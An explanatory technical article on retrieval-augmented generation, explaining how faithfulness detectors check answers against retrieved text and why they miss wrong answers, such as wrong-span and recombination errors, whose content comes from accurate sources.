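# Why faithfulness detectors miss wrong answers built from correct source material

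## How retrieval-based answering works and what a faithfulness detector checks

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique that dates from 2020, answers a question by first searching a collection of documents and then having a large language model write an answer from the results. Legal research tools, company help desks and the AI summaries above Google's search results work this way. RAG makes up for a basic limit of language models, which stop learning when their training ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model alone struggles with recent, private or obscure information. With the right documents in its input, the same model can answer a question about a contract signed last week.

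RAG systems still give wrong answers, so many operators run a second program, a faithfulness detector, after the model. The detector compares each answer with the retrieved documents and flags any answer they do not support. Some wrong answers pass this check because everything in them comes from the documents.

### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system converts its source files to plain text and cuts the text into chunks. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest chunks of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 10 to 15% so that a sentence near a boundary keeps some of its context. The system then indexes every chunk, often in two ways. A keyword index records which terms each chunk contains and gives rare terms more weight than common ones. For the other index, a neural network turns each chunk into a list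 of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Keyword search is good at finding exact names, dates and reference numbers, while embedding search can find a passage that has the same meaning in different words.

Whether keyword or embedding search works better depends on the material. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) compared the two on specialist Greek documents, using a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1. A standard keyword formula with no trained parameters scored 0.757, and an off-the-shelf embedding model with eight billion parameters scored 0.680. A much smaller embedding model that the researchers had trained on Greek examples scored 0.835. Many systems run both searches and merge the results.

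When a question arrives, the system may first rewrite it, for instance by spelling out an abbreviation or splitting a compound question in two. The search then returns a large pool of candidate chunks, sometimes a hundred or more. A slower, more accurate model called the re-ranker scores each chunk against the question and reorders the pool. The system keeps only the top few chunks. The pipeline in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps five.

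After retrieval, the system in the experiments of *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) joins the five best chunks in document order, pastes them into a prompt above the question, and tells the model, GPT-5, to answer based on that context. The model then writes its answer token by token, as it would any other text. The instruction makes an answer drawn from the chunks more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will use them, or use the right part of them.

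Training can make it more likely still. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 30-billion-parameter model on questions in which the one relevant passage sat at a random position among two to five misleading ones. The model had to answer and cite the passage by number. In about a fifth of the examples, the relevant passage was missing and the model had to decline to answer. After training, a judging model accepted 66.9% of its answers on their benchmark as correct, up from 29.4%, a large gain that still left about a third of the answers short of correct.

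### Why a detector comes after the model

In an early and much-cited test of commercial legal research tools built on retrieval, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hallucination-Free?* that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of a fixed set of queries accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the products in the study appear to be older versions. But hallucination, the field's usual word for fluent text that the evidence does not support, is still a problem. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) puts hallucination rates in RAG systems at 5 to 20% on domain-specific tasks. These errors are also hard to spot by eye. Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that one unsupported sentence in an otherwise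 sound summary can mislead a reader who has no reason to doubt it.

Cloud companies sell detectors as a standard component. Microsoft calls its detector *Groundedness detection*. Amazon's detector, described in AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, takes the source text, the user's question and the model's response, and returns two scores. The grounding score measures whether the source supports the response, and the relevance score measures whether the response addresses the question. The operator sets a minimum for each score, say 0.7, and the service blocks any response that falls below either one. In Amazon's example, the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, the user asks for Japan's, and the response says that London is the capital of the UK. The response is grounded in the source but doesn't answer the question, so only the relevance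 check can block it.

Besides blocking an answer, a detector can prompt the system to try again. In *SIRIN*, a toolkit for building such checks, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) added two of them to a system that stores facts from long conversations and retrieves them later. The first tests, before the model writes, whether the retrieved text is enough to answer the question. The second tests whether the finished answer is faithful to that text. Depending on the results, the system serves the answer, tries again or declines. With a language model doing both checks, accuracy on the answers that users received rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, but the system declined 35.9% of the questions. Per hundred questions, the unchecked system gave about 62 right answers and 38 wrong ones, and the checked system gave about 51 right and 13 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse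 a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The Tarn Bridge passage

A small invented case makes the terms concrete. Suppose that the search has returned this passage, and that everything in it is true:

> Tarn Bridge opened to trains in 1931. A road deck was added in 1958. Trains stopped using it in 1974.

The user asks when cars could first cross the bridge. The right answer is 1958.

The *context* is the retrieved text that the answering model receives along with the question, here the three sentences about the bridge. *Correctness* belongs to an answer that gives what the question asked for and is true, as "1958" does. *Faithfulness*, also called groundedness, belongs to an answer whose every claim has support in the context. "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974" is faithful. "The bridge is made of steel" is not, even if the bridge is in fact made of steel, because the passage does not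 mention steel. (Researchers also speak of the faithfulness of a model's stated reasoning, meaning whether the steps it writes out reflect how it reached its answer, and that is a different notion.)

Most detectors define "support" as *entailment*. A text, the premise, entails a statement, the hypothesis, if the statement must be true whenever the text is true. The passage entails "Trains used Tarn Bridge for more than forty years", since 1931 to 1974 is 43 years. Natural language inference (NLI) models learn to judge entailment from labelled pairs of texts. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes the usual way to turn one into a detector, with the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three possible verdicts: the evidence may support a claim, contradict it ("Trains used the bridge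 until 1980") or leave it undetermined, as with the steel.

Long answers usually mix supported and unsupported claims, so many detectors first split them into *atomic claims*, short statements of one fact each. "The bridge opened in 1931 and is made of steel" becomes "The bridge opened in 1931" and "The bridge is made of steel". Van Duijn and colleagues write a common faithfulness score as the number of outputs that the context entails divided by the total number of outputs. If each claim counts as one output and the context supports only one of the two, this answer scores 0.5.

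Even the right answer requires a small inference, because the passage mentions a road deck but never mentions cars. People make this inference without noticing, but a strict detector may penalize it. The default version of Amazon's check, for example, lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored correctness against a reference answer prepared in advance, and faithfulness against the retrieved text. In live use there is no reference answer, so a detector checks the answer against the retrieved text instead. Faithfulness is a sensible substitute for correctness as long as the two coincide, but an answer can be faithful and wrong, or unfaithful and correct.

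Oumi, a company that makes tools for building AI models, measured both correctness and support in Google's AI Overviews, using a set of factual questions with known answers. In early 2026, about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% under Google's earlier model to 56% under its newer one. Some of the gap between correctness and support arises because Oumi judged correctness only on the fact in question but judged support on every claim in the overview. Oumi also could not see what text Google had given its model, and Google objected that the question set contained errors and was unlike what people search for.

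By contrast, Parchiev and colleagues found that 37.6% of their system's answers were wrong without any checks, but counted only 20.2% as strictly unfaithful. So at least 17 in every hundred answers were wrong for some reason other than a strict lack of support. Some of these errors probably occurred because the search fetched the wrong text. Others may be the kind that the bridge passage can produce even when the search works correctly.

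### Four bad answers

The model could get the bridge question wrong in many ways. Four of them are worth keeping in mind.

- "1962". This is a *fabrication*, a claim with no basis in the context. The date appears nowhere in the passage.
- "1931". The date is in the passage, but it belongs to trains. This is a *wrong-span error*: the answer is a detail from the context that belongs to another entity, date, condition or question. It is also elliptical, meaning that a reader has to supply the rest of the sentence from the question.
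- "Cars could first cross in 1931". The same wrong-span error, written out as a full sentence that anyone can hold against the passage.
- "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974. A road deck was added." Each sentence is true. The order suggests that the deck came after the trains had gone, so a reader will conclude that cars first crossed in 1974 or later. This is a *recombination error*, in which separately true statements join into a whole that says or implies something false.

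The answers after "1962" are all *in-source errors*, wrong answers whose words and facts come from accurate context. The two versions of "1931" mean the same thing to a person who has just asked the question, but a program that compares text with text has only a bare date in one case and a checkable statement in the other.

### How researchers score detectors, and the main families

Most detectors give each answer a score, which is higher for more suspicious answers. Researchers usually grade detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a random bad answer scores higher than a random good one. Say a detector gives two bad answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two good answers 0.6 and 0.2. The bad answer scores higher in three of the four possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An operator still has to choose the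 score above which to flag an answer, and AUROC doesn't determine that threshold.

Published detector scores look good. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), for example, reports AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. But an AUROC holds only for the mix of bad answers in the test set. Belikova and Rykov stress that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and that a detector that does well on one kind of error may have been tested on few examples of another. Scores also depend on the labels. According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), the RAGTruth annotators left many hallucinated passages unmarked, so a detector that correctly flags one of them is penalized.

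The detectors themselves fall into a handful of families.

- Novelty signals rise as an answer contains more words, entities or meaning not found in the context; the matching of names, numbers and phrases by Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, is a close relative.
- Entailment checkers use an NLI model to test whether the context supports each claim, and model judges put that question to a general language model in a prompt.
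- Internal signals come from a language model's own workings, such as its token probabilities or hidden states (the numbers that pass between its layers), which *CORTEX* (2026) compares with and without the documents in the input.
- Span-level detectors mark which words of an answer lack support.
- Attribution methods link a statement to the text that supports it or that caused the model to write it, for example, in Bouke's work, by removing one chunk at a time and finding the removal that makes a sentence least likely.

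The families overlap, since a span-level detector may run on internal signals, and an attribution method may use an entailment model to confirm a link. Novelty signals, entailment checkers and model judges need only text, so they work with any answering model, including one that a company offers only as a paid online service. Methods that read internal signals need access to the model's workings, or a second, open model that rereads the answer in its place. When a detector marks individual words, an operator can turn the marks into a verdict on the whole answer by rejecting any answer that contains one, but a single score for the whole answer does not show which words to distrust.

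## Why an answer can be faithful to its source and still wrong

A detector needs only the context and the answer to test for support, but correctness also depends on the question and the facts. Suppose a model has read the Tarn Bridge passage and answered "1931". That is right if the user asked when trains first crossed the bridge, but wrong if the user asked when cars could first cross. The passage and the answer are the same in both cases, so a detector that compares only those two must give the same result.

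Any claim entailed by a true passage is also true, so an answer that an accurate context strictly supports contains no false statement. It can still fail the user. If the user asks when cars could first cross the bridge, "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974" is true but doesn't answer the question. A detector may also interpret a short answer differently from the user. It may read "1931" as "The bridge opened to trains in 1931", which the passage entails, while the user reads it as "Cars could first cross in 1931", which the passage doesn't entail. A recombination error can also mislead by implying something that none of its sentences states.

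Detectors also make plain mistakes in judging faithfulness. The source does not strictly entail the full statement "Cars could first cross in 1931", so a detector that marks it as faithful is wrong.

### Support without correctness, and the reverse

An answer can be supported by its source or not, and correct or not, which gives four combinations. Here are examples of each for the question about cars, assuming the road deck is in fact steel.

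| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "1958" | "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974" |
| Unsupported | "1958, on a steel deck" | "1962" |

An unsupported answer can be correct because the model learned the fact in training or because it guessed well. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) isolated guessing by giving each prompt two possible sets of hidden facts, with the same answer right under one set and wrong under the other. In 21 of 64 cases where a model needed to look something up, it gave an unsupported answer. Eleven were right and ten were wrong, and nothing the model had seen could have distinguished them. When a control program made the model fetch the missing evidence, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones.

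In practice, a more common worry is that models answer from memory. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a team's account of a contest in scientific question answering, reports that GPT-5.5 generally led the official scores but reached only 0.417 on faithfulness to its citations. The model picked out the relevant documents well, but the details in its answers mostly came from its training.

Reasoning can also stray from the source and still reach the right answer. A model might reason that the bridge closed for a year while engineers fitted the deck, so cars could first cross in 1958. The date is right, even though the model invented the closure. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) measured how often this happens in 437 step-by-step answers from ten models, with human labels on all 2,044 steps. A step is faithful if the context supports everything it adds, or if it follows validly from the context.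 Of the answers with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct conclusion. These were hard cases, because the researchers picked answers on which automated judges had disagreed. They also found the opposite pattern, in which every step was faithful but the final answer was wrong.

### Three faults that look similar

A wrong answer that the context supports can come from an error by the answering model or from any of three other faults, each of which needs a different repair.

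A faithful answer can be wrong because the source is false or out of date. If the passage misprinted the year of the road deck as 1985, a model that read it correctly would answer "1985", which is faithful but wrong. In that case, the document needs correcting. The search may also return the wrong document, such as an accurate page about another Tarn Bridge, which got its road deck in 1926. The answer "1926" would then be faithful to that page but wrong for the bridge in question, and the search would need fixing.

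The context may also lack the answer. If a chunk boundary cut off the sentence about the road deck, the model should decline to answer. If it answers "1931" instead, it has made a wrong-span error that closer reading could not have prevented, because the right date wasn't in the context. Models often do answer in this position. The reader that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained to decline when the relevant passage was missing did so for only 30.5% of 1,234 unanswerable questions. Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, found a similar problem in a system that answers questions about research papers and cites the page. An early version often left the right page out of what the model could read. The model cited something anyway in 31 of 45 such cases, and cited correctly in 7.

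Missing information can account for a large part of the gap between faithfulness and correctness. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, asked Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, 100 questions about an invented company whose facts were scattered across documents, task records and chat messages. With the documents alone, the model scored 0.835 for faithfulness and 0.53 for correctness. With all three sources, it scored 0.900 and 0.745, and the gap shrank by about half. Both scores come from keyword rules. The faithfulness score also gives the model credit for admitting it lacks the evidence, even when the question has an answer, so refusals may account for some of the remaining gap.

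To isolate in-source errors, a test must always give the model the right passage, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did for the answerable questions in their benchmark. Their trained model's answers were faithful 84.5% of the time and correct 66.9% of the time. Even if every correct answer was also faithful, 17.6% of all answers were faithful but wrong. This minimum rose with the amount of text, from about 10% with eight passages in the context (86.1% faithful, 76.5% correct) to about 20% with forty (79.4% faithful, 59.3% correct). Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that a long context mostly reduces the model's ability to find the answer, and reduces its faithfulness to the source much less. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the judging model came from the same family as the model that wrote the reference answers.

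### Counting the wrong claims that have support

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, introduced a way to sort wrong claims by where they came from. Their method needs a reference answer. A language model splits the reference answer and the system's answer into atomic claims. A claim in the system's answer counts as right if the reference answer entails it, and as wrong otherwise. The model then compares the claims with the retrieved chunks. A chunk is relevant if it entails at least one claim in the reference answer, and irrelevant if it entails none. This gives three measures, each a share of all the claims in the system's answer:

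- relevant noise sensitivity, for wrong claims that a relevant chunk entails
- irrelevant noise sensitivity, for wrong claims that an irrelevant chunk entails
- hallucination, for wrong claims that no chunk entails

There can also be right claims that no chunk entails. Ru and colleagues call their share self-knowledge, because the model must have supplied them itself. Let noise sensitivity stand for the share of claims that are wrong but that some chunk, relevant or not, entails. Let precision stand for the share of claims that are right. Then:

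faithfulness = 1 − hallucination − self-knowledge

precision = 1 − hallucination − noise sensitivity

The formula for faithfulness does not include noise sensitivity, so a wrong claim that the model took from a retrieved chunk counts as a success, just as a correct one does.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The source supports nine of them, but two of those nine are wrong, and so is the unsupported claim. Faithfulness is therefore 0.9, while precision is 0.7 because only seven claims are right. Deleting the unsupported claim would raise faithfulness to 1.0 but leave the two supported errors in the answer.

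Ru and colleagues used these measures to test eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields. The systems paired two search methods with four models of the time (GPT-4, Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 3). Faithfulness ranged from 87.9% to 95.9%, but precision was only 52.1% to 62.0%. Hallucination made up 3.3% to 9.8% of claims and irrelevant noise sensitivity 3.5% to 6.1%, while relevant noise sensitivity was far higher, at 26.2% to 36.5%. In every system, roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the wrong claims came from chunks that also held part of the right answer. Ru and colleagues infer that models tend to rely on everything in a relevant chunk, including the parts unrelated to the question.

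Faithfulness and noise sensitivity rose together in two comparisons. Replacing keyword search with embedding search raised faithfulness by about three to five points for each model and precision by less than two, while relevant noise sensitivity went up in every case. In a smaller experiment, rewriting the prompt to ask explicitly for faithful answers that ignored irrelevant material raised faithfulness from 92.2% to 93.6% and noise sensitivity from 35.4% to 38.1%. An operator who watched only the faithfulness score would have counted both changes as improvements.

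The noise-sensitivity figures overstate how often such systems mislead people, perhaps by a lot. "Wrong" here means only that the reference answer does not entail the claim. If the reference answer to the bridge question is "1958", then "1958. Trains used the bridge until 1974" counts as one right claim and one wrong one, although a user would probably welcome both. The systems' answers averaged 9 to 12 claims, so they could include many harmless extras. If the chunk is accurate and the entailment test is sound, a claim in this group must be true and can be wrong only as a reply to the question. The benchmark can't distinguish a useful aside from a detail the model offered in place of the answer.

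Human judgments avoid this problem and also suggest that faithfulness is a poor stand-in for correctness. Ru and colleagues asked annotators to compare 280 pairs of answers. The annotators' preferences on correctness had a correlation of only 0.08 with the faithfulness score from RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit.

Some newer studies judge whole answers for both support and correctness. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for four systems that answer questions about long conversations from stored notes. Depending on the system, 62.2% to 82.3% of answers were fully supported, and 55.4% to 73.6% were both fully supported and correct. The difference within each system was 4.5 to 8.7 percentage points, so about 6% to 11% of the fully supported answers were wrong. That is much lower than the noise-sensitivity figures suggest and probably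 closer to what a user would notice, though conversation notes are a rather special kind of source.

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a guide to replacing the model inside a working product, reports how a faithfulness metric performed on one set of 54 answers. The metric passed 36 of the 40 correct answers (90%) and 11 of the 14 incorrect ones (79%), so a pass gave the operator little information about whether an answer was correct. With only 14 incorrect answers, the 79% figure could easily be off by twenty points.

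### When a system withholds unsupported answers

Chauhan expected support to predict correctness, and tested this on the finished version of the research-paper system. A model compared each answer with the text of the pages the answer cited. It was told to treat any claim not stated in those pages as unsupported, even if the claim was true. The test covered 41 multiple-choice answers and 26 free-form ones.

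| | Correct among supported answers | Correct among unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Free-form | 8 of 14 | 5 of 12 |

Support made no visible difference to whether multiple-choice answers were correct, and perhaps a slight difference for free-form answers. Chauhan concludes that support and correctness were close to independent on this data, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate link. "Unsupported" here means only that the cited pages did not support the answer. The model had usually read the whole paper, so the evidence may have been on a page it did not cite. The free-form scoring also required an exact match with the reference answer, so it marked some good but terse answers as wrong.

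Withholding the unsupported multiple-choice answers would have cut accuracy from 0.902 (37 of 41) to 0.537 (22 of 41). Chauhan blames the scoring, which counts a blank the same as a wrong answer and so can never reward withholding an answer. Even with fairer scoring, the check would have done poorly on these questions, because it would have withheld fifteen right answers to stop one wrong one and let three other wrong answers through. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than fifteen times as much harm as a right answer does good. On the free-form questions, the same check would have removed seven wrong answers and five right ones, which many operators would accept.

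### What faithfulness should cover

When a detector passes an in-source error, has it failed? Researchers disagree, partly because they use the word "faithfulness" for different things.

Under the loosest definition in use, an answer is faithful if it doesn't contradict the context, so even the steel bridge example would pass. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a tool that works this way. Scores were between 0.893 and 0.902 whichever search method supplied the text. With no retrieved text, the score rose to 0.978, because an answer can't contradict an empty context.

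*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) goes to the other extreme, defining faithfulness as accuracy on all questions for which the model had enough information to answer correctly. Its test, RIKER, generates leases, sales reports and staff reviews from a database of invented facts, so every question has a known answer. If a model is asked for the monthly rent and gives the deposit instead, the answer is unfaithful, even though both figures are in the lease. Roig argues that this matches how businesses use "hallucination", to mean any confident wrong answer when the right one was available.

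Roig reports misreading and invention separately. Given about 32,000 tokens of documents, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 91.4% of single-document questions correctly, compared with 84.5% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. But it also made up answers to 40.9% of the questions about things the documents did not contain, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. A combined score would hide that the model with more correct answers on single-document questions also made up answers more often.

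The main argument for keeping faithfulness narrow is that it helps an operator tell two faults apart. Chauhan's check was built to test whether an answer's own citation supported it, and it did. If answers lack support, the operator knows that the model is adding material, and if they are supported but still wrong, the operator knows to look at how the system matches details to questions. The practical argument is that Roig's measure needs an answer key, so it cannot run on a live system.

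The argument for the broad definition starts with what the user needs. If someone asks about cars and is told "1931", it doesn't help them that the date appears in the passage. A company that advertises 95% faithfulness also invites customers to think that 95% of its answers are right. And the evidence against an in-source error is often already in the context, unlike the evidence against an error in the source itself. The accurate passage gives 1958 for the road deck, so a careful reader who knows the question can see that "1931" is wrong. If the passage had misprinted that date, no detector could learn from it that the true date was 1958.

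Much of the disagreement disappears when a detector reads the answer together with the question. The answer "1931" then becomes the claim "Cars could first cross in 1931". The passage does not entail that claim, so the narrow definition also rejects it. Pham and colleagues already count such cases as unfaithful, under a category called Confusion, which covers steps where a model attaches information from the context to the wrong entity.

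The two definitions still give different results for answers that are true as written. "Trains stopped using the bridge in 1974" is faithful in the narrow sense however the detector interprets it, and a separate relevance check, like the one Amazon sells, is the natural way to catch it. The misleading pair of sentences about the trains and the road deck is harder to catch because each sentence is true and on topic. A narrow detector can flag the pair only if it counts what a reader will infer as one of the answer's claims.

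## Answers taken from the wrong part of the right passage

In a wrong-span error, the user gets a real detail from the context, but it belongs to something other than what they asked about. The table shows five common forms. Three of the examples use a list of bank charges from AWS documentation. In that list, opening a checking account is free, keeping one costs $10 a month, international transfers cost 1%, domestic transfers are free, and paying a credit card bill late costs 23.99%.

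| What is wrong | Question | Wrong answer | What the detail belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | What does it cost to use a checking account? | 23.99% | Credit cards |
| Date | When could cars first cross Tarn Bridge? | 1931 | Trains |
| Quantity | What is the monthly rent? | $2,400 | The deposit in the same lease |
| Condition | What does a domestic transfer cost? | 1% | International transfers |
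| Scope | Does a checking account cost anything? | No | Opening the account, but not keeping it |

The same mistake can be easy or impossible to detect, depending on how the model words it. The Tarn Bridge passage gives 1931 for the first trains, 1958 for the road deck and 1974 for the last trains. A model that picks the wrong date for the first cars might write any of these:

- "1931". The bare date hides its claim, so a detector may complete it differently from the user.
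- "It opened to trains in 1931". This is a complete and true sentence that answers another question.
- "Cars could first cross in 1931". This is a complete and false sentence, so an ideal entailment checker would reject it.

A detector that isn't given the question can't reliably catch the bare date or the true sentence about trains. It can catch the false sentence about cars if it judges entailment well enough, though real detectors often don't.

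### What a detector cannot know without the question

A detector that receives only the context and the answer must give "1931" the same score whether the user asked about trains or cars. At any threshold, it therefore passes both the right answer and the wrong one, or blocks both. The same is true of "It opened to trains in 1931". But a detector can always block "Cars could first cross in 1931" without blocking a right answer, because that sentence is not a right answer to any question.

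On some test sets, a detector that doesn't see the question can do no better than chance. For example, pairing three questions, about the first trains, the first cars and the last trains, with each of the bare answers "1931", "1958" and "1974" gives three right pairs and six wrong ones. Each date appears once among the right pairs and twice among the wrong ones, so the detector's scores have the same distribution in both groups. Its AUROC is exactly 0.5, counting ties as half, however well it checks answers against the passage.

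Real users' questions are less balanced. If most people who ask about a bridge want to know when it opened, a detector could do better than chance by assuming that was the question. Chat models also tend to answer in full sentences that repeat part of the question, so many wrong-span errors can be checked. Neither helps when the answer is short and the question is unusual.

Some commercial detectors do check answers without the question. The service in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* takes an answer, up to 200 source texts and a threshold for citations. Google's example uses two texts about the film *Titanic*, which together give the film's release date and the date the ship sank. The answer "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It was released in 1997." gets a support score of 0.99. If the user had asked when the ship sank, the request and the score would have been the same.

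Giving the detector the question helps only if the detector uses it to work out what the answer claims. *HeriKGQA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about sensor data from cultural heritage sites. Before the system returns an answer, a program checks that every number in it appears in the retrieved data, in facts computed from that data, or in the question. The program does not check that the number belongs to the right sensor, site or time, so one room's humidity could pass as another's. The system reduces this risk earlier by computing distances and alarm verdicts in code, so that the language model only has to phrase them.

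### Rewriting the question and answer as one statement

One remedy is to merge the question and the answer into a single statement and test that. A bare "1931" then becomes a claim about cars, which an entailment checker can reject. With "It opened to trains in 1931", the result depends on how the converter rewrites the answer. It may use the date to answer the question, which produces the same false claim about cars, or it may leave the sentence unchanged, in which case the checker accepts it.

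Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, built a full version of this remedy, before chatbots were common. It has four steps:

1. A question-answering model picks a span of words from a document as its answer.
2. A converter, which is a language model trained for the purpose, rewrites the question and the span as a statement.
3. A second rewriting model takes the sentence that contains the span and makes it understandable on its own, for example by changing "The series" to "The series The Good Place".
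4. An NLI model judges whether the rewritten sentence entails the statement.

Their first test used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which some questions have no answer in the paragraph. The question-answering model still returned a span for these, so the test consists almost entirely of wrong-span errors. One question asked which naval base fell to the Normans, and the model returned "Dyrrachium". In the paragraph, Dyrrachium is a naval base that fell to the Byzantines. The NLI model correctly classified "The naval base Dyrrachium fell to the Normans" as not entailed by the paragraph.

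Overall, the detector rejected 78.5% of the answers to unanswerable questions and accepted 82.5% of the reference answers to answerable ones. This is a useful signal, but filtering answers with it would discard many correct ones. If ten answers in every hundred were wrong, a detector with these rates would block about eight of them, along with about sixteen of the ninety right ones.

A second test let the system answer only the questions it was most confident about. Chen and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, here from 0 to 100. On the most confident 20% of questions, F1 rose from 81.6 with the question-answering model's own confidence to 87.1 when they added the entailment score. The gain required an NLI model trained partly on converted question-answer pairs. NLI models trained only on standard entailment data ranked answers too poorly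 to work as verifiers by themselves. Results also got worse on every dataset when the researchers skipped the conversion and just joined the answer to the question.

They then examined 300 of the verifier's errors by hand. In 220, it had rejected an answer labeled right in the dataset, and in 80 it had accepted one labeled wrong.

| Why the verifier accepted a "wrong" answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| The dataset's reference answers were incomplete or mistaken | 26 |
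| The span overlapped the reference answer and was acceptable | 23 |
| The NLI model misjudged entailment | 26 |
| The converter produced a bad statement | 5 |

Of the 80 answers, 49 were acceptable or had a faulty label, and only 31 were real misses. The sample contains only errors, so it shows what kinds occur but not how often. Many of the 220 rejections were also defensible. In 67, the answer was right but the passage did not establish it. For example, the verifier rejected John von Neumann as the developer of the central processing unit because the source sentence did not mention a CPU. Chen and colleagues argue that rejection is the better result in such cases.

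Two of the errors show how the remedy can fail. In the first, the question asked who Darrell's brother is in the television series *The Walking Dead*. The right answer was Merle Dixon, and the source sentence describes Merle as having a younger brother, Daryl. The question-answering model answered "Daryl". The converter correctly turned this into an explicit false claim, "Daryl is darrell brother in the walking dead", but the NLI model wrongly accepted it. The sentence has the right names and the right relationship, but it makes Daryl his own brother. The misspelling in the question may have helped to hide this.

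In the other case, the conversion failed. The question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the answer was "Mike Pence". The converter wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which was true at the time but left out the request for an age, so the statement no longer contained the error. Chen and colleagues suggest adding a check on what the question presupposes. Another question opened with a long statement about Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party and then asked what else people called the party. The converter copied the opening statement and left out the answer, so the NLI model had no answer to test.

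General language models can now convert a question and its answer into a statement. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) prompts an open model, gpt-oss-20b, to turn each option of a multiple-choice question, right or wrong, into a statement. The prompt forbids shortening or omitting anything, which might have prevented the error on the question about Pence's age. The claim extractor in *JointCQ* (2025) receives both the question and the answer, and must write claims that a reader can understand without seeing either.

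Other detectors deliberately leave out the question. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) contains only the answer and instructs the model to copy claims exactly, even implausible ones. Exact copying matters because a model that rephrases a claim may silently correct it, and the detector would then approve something the user never saw. But if the answer is only "1931", the extractor has no information about what is supposed to have happened that year. A converter has to use the question to complete the claim without correcting the answer's mistake.

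Even a modern model judge with all the relevant information can miss many wrong answers. The judge that Chauhan used to check citations also received the question, yet it marked 9 of the 17 wrong answers as supported. It was the same model that ran the rest of the system, so it may have repeated the original misreadings. The 17 answers include errors of every kind, not only wrong spans.

### Checking relevance separately

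Many toolkits leave the answer unchanged and add a second score for whether it addresses the question. For Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a language model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer could be responding to, three by default. The score is the average cosine similarity between the embedding of the user's question and those of the generated questions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated.

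answer relevance = (1/N) × [cos(E(q), E(q₁)) + … + cos(E(q), E(q_N))]

Here q is the user's question, q₁ to q_N are the generated questions, and E turns a question into its embedding.

In Ragas' example, the user asks when the first Super Bowl was, and the system's answer that it took place on January 15, 1967 scores 0.917. If the answer gave the year as 1976, the score would barely change, because a language model would still infer that the question was about the date of the first Super Bowl. Ragas states that the metric does not evaluate factual accuracy.

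For the Tarn Bridge question, this formula gives "Cars could first cross in 1931" a score close to 1, although the answer is false, because the user's question is easy to infer from it. "1931" and the correct answer, "1958", both score low because either could answer many different questions. "It opened to trains in 1931" suggests a question about trains, so it should score lower than a sentence about cars. How much lower depends on the embedding model, since both questions ask when a kind of traffic first used the same bridge.

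A model can therefore score high on both faithfulness and relevance but still be inaccurate. In *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering*, Ros, Pov and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 200 questions about Cambodian telecom documents. SeaLLMs-v3-7B scored 0.846 for faithfulness and 0.867 for relevance, but only 0.352 for factual correctness, an F1 score over the statements in the answer. The model with the second-highest relevance had the lowest factual correctness. Misreading probably explains only part of the low correctness, because the right chunk was among the three retrieved for just 28.5% of the questions. Ros and colleagues advise using relevance only to compare systems, not as an absolute measure.

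AWS uses banking examples to distinguish Amazon's grounding score from its relevance score. In one, a user asks what it costs to use a checking account. The reply "the late payment fee for a credit card is 23.99%" is true but fails on relevance. In another, a user asks about the transaction charge on a credit card. The reply that it is 23.99% answers the question but fails on grounding, because the source gives that figure for late payments.

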